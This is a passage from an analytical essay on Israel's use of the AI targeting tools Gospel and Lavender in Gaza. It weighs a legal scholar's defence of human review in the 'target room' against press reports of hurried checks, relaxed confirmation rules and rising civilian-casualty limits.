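But they argue that +972 described only a very early step. They say Lavender is part of intelligence gathering, and that an intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. If every proposal were reviewed this way, the 20 seconds would matter much less, because somebody else would catch the errors.

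The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott replied in *Expedient or Reckless?* on the same blog six days later. He thought the two accounts were compatible because Mimran and Dahan described how the army designed the process, while the anonymous officers described how people used it in the first weeks of the war. He noted that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. It had objected that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers could attack.

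The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, which Elliott calculated as 36 an hour. Mimran had said that an estimate of at most 50 lawyers at Southern Command was "close". Allowing for shifts and other duties, Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and he found it implausible that so few could review that many properly.

The numbers are less damning than Elliott suggests. If only one lawyer looked at each target, ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each. The first days also don't show much about AI. The Washington Post reported that the army began with a bank of targets compiled over years, and turned to the Gospel when that ran low. Elliott is more convincing when he says that old targets still needed fresh estimates of who was nearby.

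He also saw a "red flag" in Mimran and Dahan's statement that Fire Factory both develops targets and analyzes how to strike them. He thinks armies should separate the people who identify targets from those who choose the bombs. Cox, a former military lawyer, called this view misguided in the comments on the post, saying that the two groups normally work closely together. Cox also warned against trusting unnamed sources.

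Cox also wrote that military lawyers cannot review every target in a large war, and that the law doesn't require them to. He meant this as a defence of the army, but it undermines Mimran and Dahan's defence, which relied on legal advisers to catch what the analysts missed.

### How far the army vouches for itself

Much of the evidence for the target room comes from the army. Mimran and Dahan cite its assurances that several authorities examine each of the Gospel's suggestions separately, and that the analyst can see understandable reasons for them. In 2026, Mimran repeated in *JUSTICE* the claim that the army confines AI to early intelligence work, citing the army's reply to The Guardian and its letter to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, a human rights group.

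Mimran has served in the reserves as a legal adviser, and NPR reported that he had worked on targeting in earlier operations. That experience makes him a useful witness to the targeting procedure, but not to how closely units followed it after October 2023.

The Washington Post's investigation is the best check on his account, because it drew on documents and more than a dozen people. It partly supports him. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a proposed target before it entered the target bank. Vetting suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so reviews did not always take 20 seconds.

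Other findings go against him. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Former officials said that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. This is a serious problem for the target room, because reviewers can hardly guard against automation bias if they don't know that a machine made the suggestion.

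Most of these accounts are anonymous because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. They don't show how often soldiers skipped the checks. According to Elliott, the sources for +972 said Lavender marked 37,000 men. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked, or after what review.

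The army told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by Fortune (2025), that the tools produce "more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes instead that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Mimran is closer to the critics on this point than his blog posts suggest. He told The Washington Post that Western armies must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China and that it changes the pace of war, but he did not think it was a "game-changer" for quality.

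He also told the newspaper that in 2014 the army would accept the death of one civilian in an attack on a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number in the recent war at about 15 for a low-level member of Hamas, and The New York Times reported 20. These figures are limits that officers accepted in advance, not counts of the dead. The army says its assessments follow the law.

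If the later figures are right, the limit rose steeply even as the targets became less important. A lawyer in the target room could then have checked a strike carefully and still approved one that the army would have refused in 2014. Humans set that limit, so insisting on a human in the loop would not have lowered it. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) accuses Israel of genocide and argues that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the total when an army produces targets by the thousand. His commentary makes a strong claim about intent, but the point about totals doesn't depend on it. Mimran's proposals all concern individual targets or individual systems.

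### The 2026 article

Mimran returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, published in the Winter 2026 issue of *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. He keeps his main positions from 2024: a human must take the final decision, the target room remains the safeguard, and decision-support systems need legal review as means of warfare. He extends the ban on autonomous targeting from people to "individuals or objects". This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond the Headlines*, which he co-wrote and which classed Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, as an autonomous weapon and praised it for saving lives.

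Mimran's article in *JUSTICE* mostly adds detail about procedure. He writes that the Intelligence Directorate's standing rules require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Commanders should treat sensor data, the dates of images and intercepted messages as a starting point, and then apply their own judgement. Mimran also warns of algorithmic bias. Overrepresenting one group in the training data may skew a system's output, so he wants diverse data and checks before and after deployment.

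His advice on training in *JUSTICE* is the most useful part. Commanders do not need to understand the mathematics, but they should know what data the system uses, how it weighs that data and where it is vulnerable. Simulations can teach them to recognise odd results, and they should be able to consult technical experts. This partly answers his 2023 question about blame. In 2024 he and Dahan had held the commander responsible and declined to extend criminal liability to designers. Holding a commander responsible is easier to defend if the army has taught that commander how the system fails.

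Mimran is less willing than before to question whether the army does these things, and he twice offers its practice as the model to follow. In *JUSTICE* he describes Lavender in the army's words, as a "general-purpose database". He cites +972's article but leaves out its reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target and that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. He doesn't discuss The Washington Post's findings, although he was one of its sources. A written rule that an analyst must identify each target doesn't disprove soldiers' claims that colleagues ignored such rules.

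Mimran is too harsh on Israel when he writes in *JUSTICE* that the United States, "unlike Israel", reviews new weapons without belonging to the Protocol. His footnote cites an article from 2002. Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told a UN meeting on Israel's behalf that binding army directives require a legal review of new weapons. Before a project is formally approved, a military lawyer examines whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or custom restricts it. The IDF's *Publications* still lists the statement among Israel's legal positions.

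Israel says it reviews weapons, and Mimran should have reported this. His criticism may still hold for programs that recommend targets, because Yaron mentioned only weapons and weapon systems. Mimran could fairly have asked Israel whether military lawyers had reviewed the Gospel and Lavender, and what limits they had set.

Even a proper review might not have prevented what the soldiers described. Yaron said that the lawyers consider a weapon's planned and normal uses and need not foresee its misuse. They could have approved Lavender on condition that two human sources confirm each name, and the army could have dropped that condition when the war began. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, similarly argues that Gaza shows a wider failure to follow IHL, not only a breach of the duty to review. Mimran and Shany wrote in 2022 that a major software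 update arguably requires a new review. Relaxing the human checks can change a system's effects just as much, and a review that covered such changes would be harder to evade.

The army has since expanded its use of AI, including for mission planning in its 2026 operation against Iran, according to CTech's *From drones to warnings*. In November its chief of staff presented a new branch for AI and unmanned systems, The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* reported. That month, states meeting in Geneva agreed to UN talks aimed at an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were reluctant. If the talks cover only autonomous weapons, any agreement will leave out the Gospel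 and Lavender.
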